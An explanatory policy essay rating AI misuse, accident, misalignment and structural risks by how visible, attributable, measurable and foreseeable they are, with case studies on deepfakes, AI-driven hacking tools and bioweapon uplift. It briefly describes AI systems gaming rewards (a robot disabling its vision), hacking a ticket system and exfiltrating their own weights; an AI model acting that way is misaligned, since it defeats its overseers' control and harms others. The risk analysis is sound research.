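# How visible, attributable, measurable and foreseeable are the risks of AI? Misuse, accidents, misalignment and structural risks compared

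## What are the four kinds of AI risk, and what makes a risk legible?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy often sort AI risks into four kinds: misuse, accidents, misalignment and structural risks. The kinds differ in where the harm comes from and in how easily a government can notice it, find out who caused it, measure it and get warning of it in time. A government that can do none of these things will probably not act, however bad the harm is.

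Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about, as when a swindler clones a daughter's voice and phones her parents for money. An accident is harm from a system that fails, or that someone has deployed badly, without anybody intending it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, imagine an AI agent running a power grid. It does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks.)

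Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly acts against what its developers or users want, because of aims it acquired in training. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already have. A structural risk arises from the way AI changes incentives and competition, and no single actor could prevent it by behaving differently. For example, if every firm in an industry cut its safety testing because its rivals had, one firm that went back to careful testing would lose customers, and the industry would remain about as dangerous as before.

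### From two kinds to four

For some years the field divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) surveyed accidents, which it defined as any unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out new ways to clean. Or, if its designers reward it for an office free of mess, it might disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. The paper counted both as accidents. The first is still considered an accident, but most writers would now call the second misalignment, because the robot pursues its reward at the expense of the clean office its designers wanted. In older texts, therefore, "accident" often includes the scenario of a powerful system with the wrong goals.

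In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) covered cases where someone deliberately deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine another party's security. They set aside mass unemployment, a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act ever faster. They called these threats real and urgent, but the threats were indirect or came from the interaction of people who meant no harm. These threats didn't fit easily under accidents either, since every system involved might be working as designed.

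A year later, one of the report's co-authors, Allan Dafoe, turned to the risks it had left out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that talk of misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and on one prominent reading this helped to cause the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates the argument because the trains ran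 as intended and nobody misused them.

From this they drew a test, which is to change one agent's behaviour and see how much the danger falls. The change might be removing the criminal's motive or access, or making the engineer more patient and competent. If the danger falls a good deal, that agent's behaviour is the right place to intervene, as the misuse or accident view suggests. If the danger stays roughly the same, the cause lies in the structure of the situation. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

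AI can change the structure around it. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons. Structure can also shape AI, as in the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, where engineers under commercial and career pressure had switched off an emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how likely the nuclear scenario was. They argued for adding structure as a category because some harms cannot be described as misuse or accidents, and a few plausible examples are enough to show that.

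Later work adopted the addition. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, listed accident, misuse and structural risks as the things organisations have to manage, citing the 2016 paper for accidents and the 2019 article for structure. Shah and colleagues, again including Dafoe, then split accidents into misalignment and mistakes, which gave four kinds of risk. They distinguish the four by what drives each. Misuse is driven by a hostile user, misalignment by a hostile AI, mistakes by the complexity of the world, and structural risks by incentives or culture. Their definition of structural risk extends the 2019 test to machines. A harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. They use "mistakes" for the accidents that remain once misalignment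 is separated out, though Dragan and colleagues, summarising the same paper for the public, went back to "accidents". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses "accidents" in this narrower sense, for harm that people or systems cause without realising the consequences.

The border between accident and misalignment depends on what it means for a machine to know something. Shah and colleagues define this very broadly, saying that a system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, even if the system could never put it into words. A joke that falls flat because the user is at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral. A loan model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, because the bias is inside the model. This distinction is sensible for engineers, who need to know whether to inspect the model or its surroundings.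 For a regulator, it makes misalignment too broad a category, since it puts a skewed credit score in the same class as a system that deceives its developers. If misalignment requires an aim that the system pursues against its makers' or users' wishes, the loan model counts as an accident.

AI risks can also be divided in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category covers both accidents and misalignment. The report describes its categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and Shah and colleagues say the same of theirs.

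### Do real cases fit the kinds?

Some people think the categories overlap so much that the labels are misleading. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Krueger argued that a known side effect is not an accident, and that calling it one excuses developers who should have known better. He also worried that the word "accident" suggests developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

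A related complaint appears in the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone. The essay treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, so it is odd to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". In the comments, its main author went further, arguing that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three at once, and that sorting cases by which one "mostly" applies may add more confusion than it removes.

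Part of this disagreement is about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, replying to Krueger, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" seems to imply that nobody is to blame. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Another comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the law's finer distinctions: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and true accident. If "accident" means harm that nobody set out to cause, it can include recklessness and negligence, and courts can punish both.

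Real cases do mix causes, so this part of the objection is harder to dismiss than the part about words. Shah and colleagues themselves describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They answer that the kinds exist to sort remedies, so a mixed case calls for remedies from each kind involved. A developer counters misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities, securing the model against theft and monitoring users. Countering misalignment takes better ways to judge what the system is doing, plus controls that treat the system as an insider who might betray the company. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, release in stages and an automatic check on each action before the system carries it out, does much to prevent accidents. These remedies do little about a race between firms.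 Addressing that usually takes new norms or institutions that bind all of them.

A remedy for one kind of risk can even worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does what people want can also serve people who want to do terrible things. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, but a government that treated both dangers simply as "unsafe AI" could easily make one worse while addressing the other. The four kinds therefore seem worth keeping as names for causes, though they work badly as categories if every case must fit exactly one.

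### Legible to whom?

A risk is legible to the extent that a given audience can recognise and understand it. The term comes from Wei Dai's 2025 essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which calls a problem legible if it is obvious or understandable to company leaders and policymakers, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked. Dai notes that legibility is a spectrum and uses the two categories only for simplicity. Legibility is separate from seriousness, so a trivial harm can be highly legible.

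How legible a risk is depends heavily on who is looking at it. When a scammer uses a cloned voice to defraud parents over the phone, the parents know within hours that they have lost money, though they may never learn that the voice was synthetic. The company that sells the voice software may have a record of the audio but not know that it was used for fraud. A regulator sees the case in fraud statistics, which may not record whether AI was involved. The public understands what happened once a newspaper reports it.

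Developers, regulators and victims each see misalignment differently. Shah and colleagues observe that misalignment is a property of the system itself, so examining the model is enough to assess it for a given input, while assessing the other kinds of risk requires examining the wider setting. In practice, a model's developers are best placed to examine it. A regulator depends on what they disclose, and there may be no victim to complain. With a structural harm, such as the slow loss of a trade to automation, the victims feel the effect long before anyone can say what part AI played in it.

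The national regulator is the relevant audience for the question of which risks governments act on. It has legal powers but limited technical staff and no automatic access to a company's internal records. Other audiences matter because they can make a hazard legible to a regulator that would not have found it alone, for example through a victim's complaint or a developer's report.

Illegibility also makes a lack of evidence less reassuring. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that AI agents work with, applies the four kinds of risk to these agents and concludes that the structural risks are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. That may well be right, but a harm that builds up slowly, with no victim who can point to an AI system, would also produce few or no recorded cases in its early years.

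### Four criteria

A hazard's legibility to a regulator depends mostly on visibility, attributability, measurability and warning time. Visibility is whether anyone notices the harm and recognises AI's part in it. Attributability is whether anyone can trace the harm to a particular person, firm or system. Measurability is whether there is an agreed unit for counting the harm and following it over time. Warning time is whether a convincing sign comes early enough. Each has a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for the regulator.

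| Criterion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | People notice the harm soon after it happens, and AI's part is plain or comes out in a routine inquiry | People notice only some of the cases, or need specialists or a company's disclosure to establish AI's part | The harm stays hidden or blends into ordinary life, and only dedicated research brings it out |
| Attributability | A court can hold a named party responsible on a legal standard of proof | Someone could have prevented the harm, but investigators often cannot identify that party or prove its share | No single actor could have prevented the harm |
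| Measurability | Official bodies agree on a unit and publish regular counts | Counts are partial or disputed, or rely on a stand-in such as test scores | No agreed unit exists |
| Warning time | The warning lasts at least twice as long as the government needs to respond | The warning is longer than the response, but less than twice as long, or the two are too uncertain to compare | The warning is no longer than the response, or no convincing sign comes before it is too late |

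The description of the lowest attributability score, 1, repeats the definition of structural risk almost word for word. Structural hazards will therefore score 1 on attributability almost automatically, so the other three criteria are more useful for comparing the kinds of risk.

How measurable a risk is depends partly on the measures institutions create. *Challenges Associated with Creeping Disasters in Disaster Risk Science and Practice* (Staupe-Delgado and Rubin, 2022) describes how aid organisations spent about fifteen years making famine something they could officially declare. The United Nations now uses three criteria for an area: more than 20% of households have extreme food gaps, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and more than two people per 10,000 die each day. Such thresholds can produce absurd results, such as counting a crisis that kills 4,000 people in three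 months as a famine but not one that kills 100,000 over a year. Still, an imperfect measure gives officials something to track, and nobody has yet produced one for several AI hazards.

None of the four scales measures how bad a hazard is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates AI risks on both evidence and severity. Under misuse and crime, for instance, it reports many incidents, strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, and substantial actual harm. "Evidence" in that sense covers whether people notice a harm, trace it and count it. Separating these questions helps regulators, because a harm that everyone can see but nobody can trace needs a different response from one that investigators could easily trace if they heard about it.

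### When is a warning usable?

Warning time is the criterion that most easily misleads. It runs from the first sign that would convince a regulator to the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or undo serious harm. Call this interval W. Response time, R, is how long the government needs to turn a recognised warning into a measure that works. The warning is usable only if

W > R.

*Climate tipping points*, by Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, applies the same idea to climate change. It defines urgency as reaction time divided by the intervention time left, and treats a ratio above 1 as loss of control. (Multiplying urgency by probability and damage gives its measure of emergency.) In the paper's example, cutting net carbon emissions to zero takes 30 years at best, while there may already be almost no time left to prevent some tipping points.

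It is tempting to assume that slow hazards pass this test. Shah and colleagues come near to saying so: they distinguish structural risks from mistakes partly by the long time scales involved, which leave "in principle" plenty of time to counteract the cause. But what counts is the time left after recognition. Let D be the whole period from the start of the hazard to the point of no return, and L the delay before a sign convinces the regulator. Then W = D − L, and the condition becomes

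D > L + R.

A large D helps only if L does not grow along with it.

Two invented examples show how this can go wrong. Suppose ministries and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and after 18 years too few people have the skills to take those decisions back. Each year looks much like the one before, so the regulator doesn't see convincing evidence until year 15. That leaves 18 − 15 = 3 years of warning, but drafting, passing and enforcing a law takes five, so the law comes two years too late despite the 18 years available to act. Now suppose criminals start using an AI tool to break into hospital computers. An attack in month 2 convinces everyone of the danger, the damage becomes irreversible in month 14, and an emergency order takes four months. This hazard develops far faster than the first, but its 12-month warning is three times as long as the response, so it scores 3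 and the first scores 1.

There is evidence that L and R both tend to be long for slow disasters. Staupe-Delgado and Rubin explain the late recognition by trailing indicators, meaning measures such as the death rate that move only once the disaster is under way, and by the lack of a clear line between a bad situation and an emergency. The response is then slow because politicians pay for prevention now and get little credit for a disaster that never happens, and because the law in several countries releases money only after someone has declared an emergency. In South Sudan in 2017, aid organisations were slow to mobilise even though the famine warnings came in time. Staupe-Delgado (2019), in *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, adds that such disasters often fall outside the mandate of disaster agencies. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, describes the international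 community repeatedly waiting until a slow emergency turns acute and then treating it like a sudden one. If anything, AI policy faces a harder problem, because famines have happened before and responders know what they look like, which is not true of many AI hazards.

In the invented slow case, shortening either delay would be worthwhile. If an agreed indicator convinced the regulator in year 10, there would be eight years of warning for a five-year response, enough for a score of 2. If the law were already drafted and took one year to bring into force, the original three years of warning would be ample. AI developers already use the first approach for dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues describe tests that developers set to trigger before a capability reaches the real danger level, leaving a safety buffer, sometimes defined as a number of months, in which to prepare safeguards. This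 works when there is a specific capability to test for, such as help with building a biological weapon. There is no such obvious test for a gradual change in who makes decisions or in how hard firms compete.

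## How legible is the misuse of AI?

Four misuse hazards only partly support the view that misuse is the easiest kind of AI risk for a regulator to recognise. The view is plausible because somebody meant to do harm, somebody else usually suffered it, and the police have long experience of connecting the two.

| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
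| Deepfake fraud | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A biological attack could be a single catastrophe, but the other three hazards harm a few people at a time, so the point of no return, where warning time ends, is less obvious. A reasonable choice is the point at which irreversible damage reaches a national scale. Irreversible damage includes leaked medical records and sexual images that thousands of people have copied, but not stolen money that a bank can refund.

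### Deepfake fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. It asked for a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and stopped worrying. The employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). About a week after the first message, the employee checked with head office and learned that nobody there had asked for any money.

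The Hong Kong police concluded that everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a realistic synthetic copy of a real person, and that the fraudsters had made the copies from publicly available recordings. The police described the case to reporters in February without naming the firm. When Arup identified itself as the firm in May, they had still made no arrests.

In a case like this, "attribution" can mean establishing that AI was the tool or finding the person who used it. The police quickly established that AI was the tool, because the real finance chief only had to say that he had never been on the call. This is just as quick to establish in most frauds that copy a living person, because the victim notices the missing money and contacts the person who seemed to ask for it. Deepfake fraud therefore scores 3 for visibility.

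Finding the culprit is much harder, because fraudsters move the money through accounts that other people opened for them, and the organisers may live in a country that won't help. Police do sometimes succeed. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that used deepfakes and took about US$46 million from victims across Asia. But a regulator can't count on arrests like these, so attributability is 2.

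The most useful official loss figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the American public. Its report on 2025 counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. According to the trade news site PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints referred to AI, or about 2%. Those complaints involved losses of more than $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion total. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

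Those 22,364 complaints all "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The category covers more than deepfakes. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles and identity documents alongside cloned voices and fake videos. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-assisted investment scams at $632 million, about 71% of the AI-related total, which leaves much less for the scam that gets the headlines, phone calls in a relative's cloned voice. iTnews calls these losses "confirmed", but a reference to AI in a complaint may record only what the victim believed.

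The FBI said that its AI figures could be too low. Some victims never complain, and others complain without realising that the voice or face was synthetic. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to correct for the victims who never complain. It estimates, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about 7.1 times the reported ones, so the federation seems to have scaled up the AI figure by the same factor as everything else. That doesn't correct for complaints in which the victim didn't notice the AI. Some victims also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for the work of a good human mimic. The real total is probably well above the reported $893 million, but nobody can say by how much.

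British figures are less helpful. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported £1.17 billion in fraud losses for 2024 and sorted them by type of scam, such as romance or purchase fraud, rather than by whether the criminal used AI. Measurability therefore scores 2. It could rise to 3 fairly easily if investigators, rather than victims, recorded whether AI was involved and several countries used the same method.

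AI misuse does best on warning time. The first widely reported voice-cloning fraud was in 2019, when the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a caller who sounded like his German boss. More than seven years later, the losses are large and rising, but refunds and extra checks on payments can still limit them. New duties on banks or phone companies might take two or three years to bring in, so the score is 3.

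### Sexual deepfakes

In September 2023 more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, learned that boys they knew had made fake nude pictures of them. Some of the girls were as young as 11. The boys had taken ordinary photographs from social media, put them through an app and passed the results around on WhatsApp. Some of the girls would not leave the house, and someone tried to blackmail one girl with her picture. In 2024 a youth court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation.

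Unlike the Arup fraudsters, these culprits lived in the same town as their victims and had the evidence on their phones. Such cases are common because people who make sexual deepfakes often know their victims. A regulator may also be able to identify whoever supplied the tool. In 2024 San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs, though it could not name every operator. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. Around the start of 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of real people on request and posted them publicly under its own account, so it was clear which system had made them. The pictures set off investigations in several countries. Attributability is 3, but only just, because anonymous posters on specialist forums are about as hard to find as fraudsters.

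AI's role in the harm is also usually clear, because the woman in the picture knows she never posed for it. But she may not know the picture exists, because people share these images in private chats, and the subject often finds out by chance or from a friend. Visibility is therefore 2.

Surveys can reach some of the victims who never go to the police. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them. When Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, about 6% said it had happened to them, and one in eight knew a victim. The rates may differ because Thorn's respondents were younger, because deepfake apps spread between the two surveys, or because the questions were worded differently. Neither survey could count victims who don't know that a deepfake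 of them exists.

Counting the images themselves gives more dramatic numbers that are harder to interpret. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, of which 96% were pornography made without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. *The New York Times* estimated 1.8 million over nine days, counting only images of women. To tell whether the problem was getting better or worse, a regulator would first have to choose a definition of "sexualised" and keep to it.

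The official-looking series with the steepest rise is the most misleading. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, a 15-fold increase in one year. But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning data it had collected to train its AI models. Those reports concerned material in a training set, so they are little help in measuring how many new images people were generating. The measurability score is 2.

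The early signs were clear enough. In June 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. He withdrew it within days after a public outcry, but copies kept circulating. Around 2023, such tools became cheap and easy enough for schoolchildren to use. Governments therefore had about four years to act, and the American law requiring platforms to remove such images took about two years to go from bill to full effect. That ratio is just high enough for a score of 3, although most governments did not act in that time.

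### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Much of the evidence on cyberattacks dates from the autumn of 2026 and concerns ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents to carry out penetration tests, which are attacks a company commissions on its own systems to find weak points. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer published ARTEX in July, criminals and others were misusing it by August, and the developer withdrew it on 8 October. By then, attackers had used it against South Korean financial institutions, taking the personal information of about 67,000 people, and against a backup service through which they could reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

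Withdrawing ARTEX did little to stop its spread. Researchers could find about 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet in early November and had found 8,427 by December, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). About 90% of the panels found by December had first appeared after the withdrawal. Some may belong to legitimate testers, so the count measures how far the tool has spread rather than how many attacks have happened.

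Governments noticed. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency saw nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting. The tools simply search more thoroughly, work faster and cost little to run. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. (American agencies now write "super intelligence" where others write AI, under a presidential order.)

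None of these statements contains a count. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has said it responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, and official statements are generally no more precise than that.

Japan publishes figures on leaks of personal information, which companies must report to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for September and adds that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

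Something clearly changed in October, but the 830 reports don't show how many AI attacks there were. Each affected company files its own report, so a single break-in at a shared supplier can produce many. On 13 November, attackers broke into KARTE, a service that many Japanese firms use to communicate with customers. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) puts the number of companies affected at about 2,200. If each of them filed a report, this one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 that the commission received between April and mid-October. A private research firm counted only 237 breaches in all of November, so it must be counting differently. The link to AI is also an inference. Nippon.com reports a general belief that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but the commission's published totals don't count those cases separately.

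An intruder's behavior can suggest that AI was involved. The FBI lists very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of passwords discovered along the way as signs. Some ARTEX traffic also has the word "artex" in the label that software uses to identify itself, though attackers can change the label. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft's analysts reconstructed. The intruder was searching subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command the analysts recovered. When one attempt failed, the intruder adjusted a few settings and tried again. The analysts identified the tool as CyberStrikeAI, a program similar to ARTEX, but a person may still have been guiding the operation. "AI-assisted" can therefore mean anything from a person using AI to work faster to a system that carries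 out the attack on its own once it is given a target.

Records are better evidence than behaviour, and sometimes the company that runs the model has them. Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* reports that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that relied on its own coding tool, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This works only when attackers use a model that somebody else is monitoring. When the FBI examined copies of ARTEX under attackers' control, it found mostly Chinese models, chosen partly because they were cheap and showed no visible guardrails when a request looked like a security test. Attackers who download an open model and run it on their own machines leave no record with its developer.

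Without records like these, people can see AI attacks where there were none. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the warning followed widespread outages at Microsoft and several federal agencies, most of which officials attributed to technical faults. A member of the public could not have told those outages from attacks. Visibility is 2, and it could get worse. The NCSC says that current tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but that future ones may do more to avoid detection.

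In its December warning, the FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests or charges. Investigators sometimes catch hackers, and Anthropic named a group, but a company's judgement falls well short of proof in court. Attributability therefore scores 2. Measurability also scores 2, because Japan's breach reports and the count of ARTEX panels are only proxies for a number that no official body publishes.

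This hazard scores worst on warning time. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, correctly warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and that "The timeline is not years, it is months". Yet Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not seen attackers exploit more weaknesses, even though software companies were finding far more of them. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The agency responsible for watching for such attacks therefore took about two months to say publicly that the rise had begun.

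About four months passed between the June alert and the October surge in Japan, or eleven counting from Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025. In an older assessment, however, the NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. The FBI now says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. These attacks may not be "advanced" in the NCSC's sense, but a regulator who relied on its forecast would have expected more time.

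Four months, or even eleven, is short compared with the time organisations need to respond. Thousands of them have put off good security practice for years, although the NCSC says it would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Nobody can take back the personal data that leaked in the meantime. Warning time therefore scores 1. There may be more time to prepare for attacks that shut down power or water, since the NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, but replacing old systems could easily take that long.

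### AI-assisted biological weapons

There is no publicly known case of anyone using AI to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. Regulators can learn about fraud from past incidents, but if they waited for incidents here, they would have no evidence until it was too late, so they have to rely on capability tests. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes this reasoning explicit by treating a capable model as the hazard and the release of a biological agent as the event that may follow. The same capability can serve medical research, so a high score shows that a model could be dangerous if misused, but not whether anyone will misuse it.

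One of the most informative tests so far was a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a research organisation. In the summer of 2025 it recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted a series of tasks that stood in for the practical skills needed to work with viruses. Active Site published the results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

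The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect, although the result looks encouraging. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them.

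Written tests had suggested a greater risk. In 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. If that result carried over to the laboratory, novices with a chatbot should have outperformed novices with a search engine fairly easily, but in Active Site's trial they did not.

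Researchers disagree about how well written tests measure the danger. Some think these tests exaggerate it, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, which an exam does not measure. Epoch AI, a research group, argued in 2025 that many of the biological tests developers relied on left out the hardest practical obstacles. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, writing for the RAND Corporation in the same year, argued that people overrate hands-on skill as a barrier and that models can already put much of this knowledge into words. Laboratory trials also take months to run and publish, so the Active Site result describes beginners using models from mid-2025. It is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

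The laboratory trial seems the better guide to what novices could do at the time, because it measured what people managed to do. The written test is quicker and can be repeated for each new model, so it is more useful as an early warning. A regulator would want both, but nobody has established how far a rise in one predicts a rise in the other. Measurability is rated 2 because test scores are an indirect measure.

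Visibility also scores 2. People would notice a serious outbreak, but specialists would have to work out whether it was deliberate. Finding out whether AI had helped would probably require a developer's records or a suspect's computer. The capability itself becomes known mainly when a company or an outside tester decides to publish.

The 2001 anthrax letters suggest how hard it would be to find the culprit. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The investigators had enormous resources, and few people had the skills to carry out the attack. If AI helped more people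 acquire those skills, there would be more suspects. Attributability is 2, since there would be a culprit and investigators might well find them, though perhaps not in time to prevent a second attack.

Warning time could be years or close to zero. A test may reveal a dangerous capability years before anybody misuses it, or a capable person may already be trying to misuse it when the result comes out. The time needed to respond also varies. A developer can block certain requests within weeks, while a law that makes companies check orders for synthetic DNA may take years. That uncertainty gives a score of 2. Much depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or take it offline after a bad test result. Once the company has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep using the model, as happened with ARTEX after its developer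 withdrew it.

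## How legible are AI accidents?

Some AI accidents are very easy to recognise and others are almost invisible, depending mostly on how much a single case reveals. When a car crashes, it is immediately clear that something went wrong, and usually which machine was involved. After a suicide, a family may find months of conversations with a chatbot and still not know whether they made any difference. A parent whose childcare benefit stops may learn only that the payments have ended.

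| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chatbot harm to vulnerable people | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Errors and bias in automated decisions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

As with fraud and cyberattacks, the warning time ends when irreversible damage reaches a national scale.

### Driverless-car crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police arrived six minutes later. The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software interpreted the data and where the human operator was looking.

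Even with all this evidence, the explanation changed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that commentators first blamed "incredibly brittle" vision software. In May, Fortune (2018) reported preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact but automatic emergency braking was off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute the decision to turn it off to the engineers' fear that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and to pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

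The full investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), appeared 20 months after the crash and supports parts of both explanations. When the radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 40 metres, even within the limits that Uber's software placed on braking. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as standing still or as moving along the next lane.

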